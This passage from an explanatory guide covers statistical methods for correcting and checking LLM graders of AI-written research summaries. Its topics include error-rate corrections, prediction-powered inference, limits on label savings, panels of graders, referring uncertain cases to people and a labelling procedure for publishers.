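The correction from sensitivity and specificity is slightly less precise than using the expert labels alone, because the developer has to estimate both error rates from the same 200 labels, and dividing by 0.70 magnifies any error in those estimates. Lee and colleagues' results imply that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be at least about 85% for this correction to do better than the expert labels, and 85% is enough only when about half the texts have the fault. None of the seven graders they tested on chatbot comparisons was good enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was on an easier set.

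A publisher sometimes needs a yes-or-no answer rather than an estimate, such as whether fewer than 5% of summaries contain an overclaim. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test for this that uses a small labelled sample to measure the grader's error rates. The test allows for uncertainty in those rates, so a bad generator is unlikely to pass because of a lucky sample.

### What each correction assumes

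Prediction-powered inference assumes that the gap between experts and the grader is the same in the sample as in the full set of texts. Apart from chance variation, this holds for a random sample but not for one chosen to contain many faults. Suppose a developer chooses the labelled summaries so that half contain an overclaim. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the grader flags 45% of this sample, 5 percentage points below the experts' 50%. Adding those 5 points to the overall flagged rate of 30% gives an estimate of 35%, but the true rate is 28.6%.

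The other correction would still give 28.6%, because it depends only on the two error rates staying the same. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason. Publishers often build a labelled set once and reuse it for months, while the share of faulty texts changes.

But the error rates can change too, especially from one generator to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can cause serious errors. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology exam questions, and Mistral Large graded the answers. Gemma was actually better by 4.8 percentage points.

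| Estimate | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw grades put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with the same error rates for both models made the mistake much worse. The grader was far better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a grader that guesses and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Correcting with prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead.

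This was a hard case, and the grader barely beat guessing on one of the models. In mathematics, the second subject, the grader was better and prediction-powered inference gave a sensible answer, but sharing the error rates still made Qwen falsely appear to be ahead. Fiedler advises developers to report sensitivity and specificity for each generator, with intervals, and to make weaker claims when these figures are poor or differ between generators. Developers comparing two generators should therefore pay for expert labels on both.

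### A limit on how many labels a grader can save

Expert labels are the main cost of these corrections, so the natural question is how many of them a grader can replace. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, found a mathematical limit. If r is the correlation between the expert's verdicts and the grader's, then even an unlimited number of grades can make the expert labels worth at most this many times their number:

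maximum gain = 1 / (1 − r²)

In the example with a true rate of 28.6%, r² is about 0.48, so the limit is 1.9. The 200 expert labels are therefore equivalent to at most about 380, however many summaries the grader grades. With 1,000 extra summaries, they are equivalent to about 330.

Dorner and colleagues then proved that r² is at most 0.5 when the grader agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the generator's own answers are right. The gain is then at most 2, so a developer still needs at least half as many expert labels as without the grader. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the generator, the limit on the gain rises to 4.

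The limit is stricter when faults are rare. If 2% of summaries contain an overclaim, the generator is right more often (98% of the time) than the grader in the earlier table (about 90%). Nearly all the grader's flags are then false alarms, so it adds almost nothing to an estimate of how often the generator overclaims. With r² at only about 0.1, 100 expert labels combined with the grader's scores are as informative as at most about 110 expert labels alone.

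In tests on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, the gain was almost always below 2, except when leading models graded a much weaker one. The models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models a developer uses. It assumes that experts label a random sample, though more elaborate sampling rarely helped much in the tests. The theorem matters less when checking is much easier than writing, as comparing a number with a table in the source is easier than summarising the whole paper.

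The limit applies to estimating an average. A grader can still save a lot of work by finding individual texts to correct, or by showing that version 17 of a prompt produces far more flags than version 16.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a saving. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader can agree with experts 90% of the time and still score a generator 10 points too high or too low. If the grader errs in opposite directions for two generators, it could rank the worse one higher even when the true gap is almost 20 points.

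### Finding out what causes the bias

The corrections adjust a total without explaining why it was wrong. A developer who wants to fix the grader needs to know whether it is too lenient in general, favours one generator or rewards long texts. *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a regression model that estimates these effects together. In simplified form:

score = baseline + effect of the grader + effect of the generator + extra effect of that grader with that generator + effect of length

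Suppose experts and a grader score the same summaries from two generators, with these invented averages:

| | Generator X | Generator Y |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Grader | 4.2 | 3.7 |

The grader scores 0.45 points higher than the experts on average. This gap is half a point larger for X than for Y, which looks like self-preference if X and the grader come from the same company. The developer could raise the pass mark to offset the generally higher scores, but fixing the preference for X probably means changing the grader.

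The regression gives a range of plausible values for each effect, so the developer can see whether a half-point effect could be due to chance. It treats scores as ordered levels, so the step from 4 to 5 doesn't have to be the same size as the step from 3 to 4. It can also include an effect for each text, to separate texts that everyone scores low from those on which the grader and the experts disagree. *Skewed Score* illustrates the method with simulated data, so it shows how to measure biases but not how large they usually are.

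A grader that gives longer texts higher scores isn't necessarily biased, because longer texts may be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between length and human scores in a set of news summaries. Removing the effect of length made it harder to pick out the best summaries, and the share found fell from 0.52 to 0.43. The developer should therefore estimate the effect of length separately for experts and the grader, and treat only the difference as bias.

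### Panels of graders

Another way to reduce errors is to combine the verdicts of several models. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) tested this on AI-written summaries of 30 hospital stays. For each summary, senior physicians chose three facts it had to include, such as a new diagnosis. Ten models then voted on whether each fact was there, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with that of seven physicians.

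For summaries from a system based on GPT-4o, the panel had a kappa of 0.81 with the physicians' majority (95% interval 0.66 to 0.92). A single physician had an average kappa of 0.67 with the majority of the other six (0.49 to 0.83). Both intervals were wide. For summaries from a second system, based on DeepSeek-R1, the panel's kappa was 0.75, only 0.02 above a physician's. These results support the claim that the panel was about as reliable as one physician, but not that it was clearly better.

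The physicians also had a slightly harder test, because a majority of six can be tied and is a less stable standard than a majority of seven. The task was narrow, since the models only had to find a stated fact in a summary, which is much easier than deciding whether "suggested" is strong enough. A panel of three models was also statistically no worse than a physician, within the study's margin of 0.10, so a publisher may not need ten.

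Panels don't always improve accuracy. In a comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch, the middle verdict of three models was no more accurate than the best single grader on any of nine datasets, and it was up to 12.8 percentage points less accurate. The comparison slightly favours the single grader because the researchers used the same data to choose the best one. But there is also direct evidence that panels share mistakes with other graders, since the panel gave the same wrong answer on 73 of the 84 items where a separate grading model was confident and wrong.

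Letting the models discuss their scores may reduce their agreement with experts. In the study of patient summaries, Croxford and colleagues also tried a panel whose members discussed each score. The panel's scores had a correlation of 0.768 with the physicians' scores, compared with 0.818 for o3-mini alone, though the intervals overlap. In one case, o3-mini alone matched the physicians' score of 3 for organisation because it noticed that an event was in the wrong place. In the panel, two copies of the same model both proposed a 5, and a third accepted it because the other two agreed.

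It makes sense to start with one grader and add a panel only if the panel does better on expert-labelled texts. The models on the panel should come from different companies and vote separately.

### Passing uncertain cases to people

When runs or models disagree, the program can send the text to a person. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested this on pupils' short answers to science questions. Qwen 2.5 72B graded each answer ten times, and the program accepted a grade only if enough runs agreed. The table compares the loosest agreement rule with the strictest.

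| | Two possible grades | Five possible grades |
|---|---|---|
| Answers graded by the model, loosest rule | 98.2% | 92.8% |
| Accuracy on those answers | 77.4% | 59.3% |
| Answers graded by the model, strictest rule | 85.6% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy on those answers | 81.1% | 64.1% |

The figures imply that with two grades, the model was right on only about 52% of the answers that the stricter rule sent to people. It was practically guessing on these, so they were good answers to refer. With five grades, it was right on about 53% of the referred answers and 64% of the rest. The rule referred nearly two fifths of all answers to gain about 5 points in accuracy.

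Even under the strictest rule with two grades, almost a fifth of the grades the program accepted were wrong. The model made those mistakes consistently, so repeating the call could not reveal them. The tests in *Jagged Judges* suggested that disagreement between different models may be a better warning sign, but a panel can also be unanimous and wrong. People should therefore also check a few randomly chosen texts that every grader passed.

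These random checks can also be used to correct the grader's scores through prediction-powered inference. The texts that graders disagree about are unusually difficult, so the gap between experts and the grader on them is a poor guide to the gap on ordinary texts. A correction based only on these referred texts would be misleading.

### A procedure for the three scores

The following procedure is for a publisher with one generator that produces patient summaries of research. The numbers are reasonable starting points, not rules.

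1. Write a short rubric with separate scores for accuracy, audience fit and hedging, and have an expert check that a good summary can get full marks on all three.
2. Choose 200 of the generator's summaries at random. Have two qualified people score each one without seeing the grader's scores, then settle their disagreements. At ten minutes per summary, this takes about 67 hours.
3. Use half of these summaries to improve the prompt and set the pass marks. Keep the other half for the final test, because a grader will look better on the examples used to tune it.
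4. On the final test, calculate sensitivity, specificity and the average gap between the experts and the grader for each score. Compare the grader's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with each other.
5. Add planted faults, both severe and slight, to summaries that experts have approved, and count how many the grader catches.
6. Run the grader on every new summary. Report the corrected rates and averages with their intervals, next to the raw figures.
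7. Send flagged summaries and split verdicts to an editor, along with a small random sample of those that passed.

The three scores need different people to label them:

| Score | Who should label the sample | What they should record |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A subject expert with the full paper | The score and any unsupported claim |
| Audience fit | An editor, and patients who answer questions about the text | The score, and what the patients misunderstood |
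| Hedging | A researcher who can judge the study's design | The score, and whether the text overclaims or underclaims |

Overclaims and underclaims need separate rates. If a new prompt removes ten overclaims and adds ten underclaims of the same size, the average hedging score won't change.

If faults are rare, a random sample of 200 summaries may contain only three or four, which is too few to measure sensitivity. The publisher can instead choose 100 flagged summaries and 100 passed ones at random, then weight each group by its share of all summaries. In the earlier example, 11.4% of summaries were flagged, and 14% of those contained an overclaim. The other 88.6% passed, and about 0.45% of those contained one. Adding 0.114 × 0.14 to 0.886 × 0.0045 gives about 2%, which is the true rate.

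The publisher should also keep the same version of the grading model for as long as possible, and regrade the labelled summaries whenever the model, prompt or rubric changes. Rohlfs and colleagues report that an upgrade by the model's supplier cut MagicSchool's pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a single day. The text had not got worse, but the team took some time to establish that. Regrading a hundred labelled summaries would have shown it within minutes, for about $5 at the price Croxford and colleagues paid. If the publisher changes the generator, it will need new expert labels, because the grader may make different mistakes on the new generator's text.
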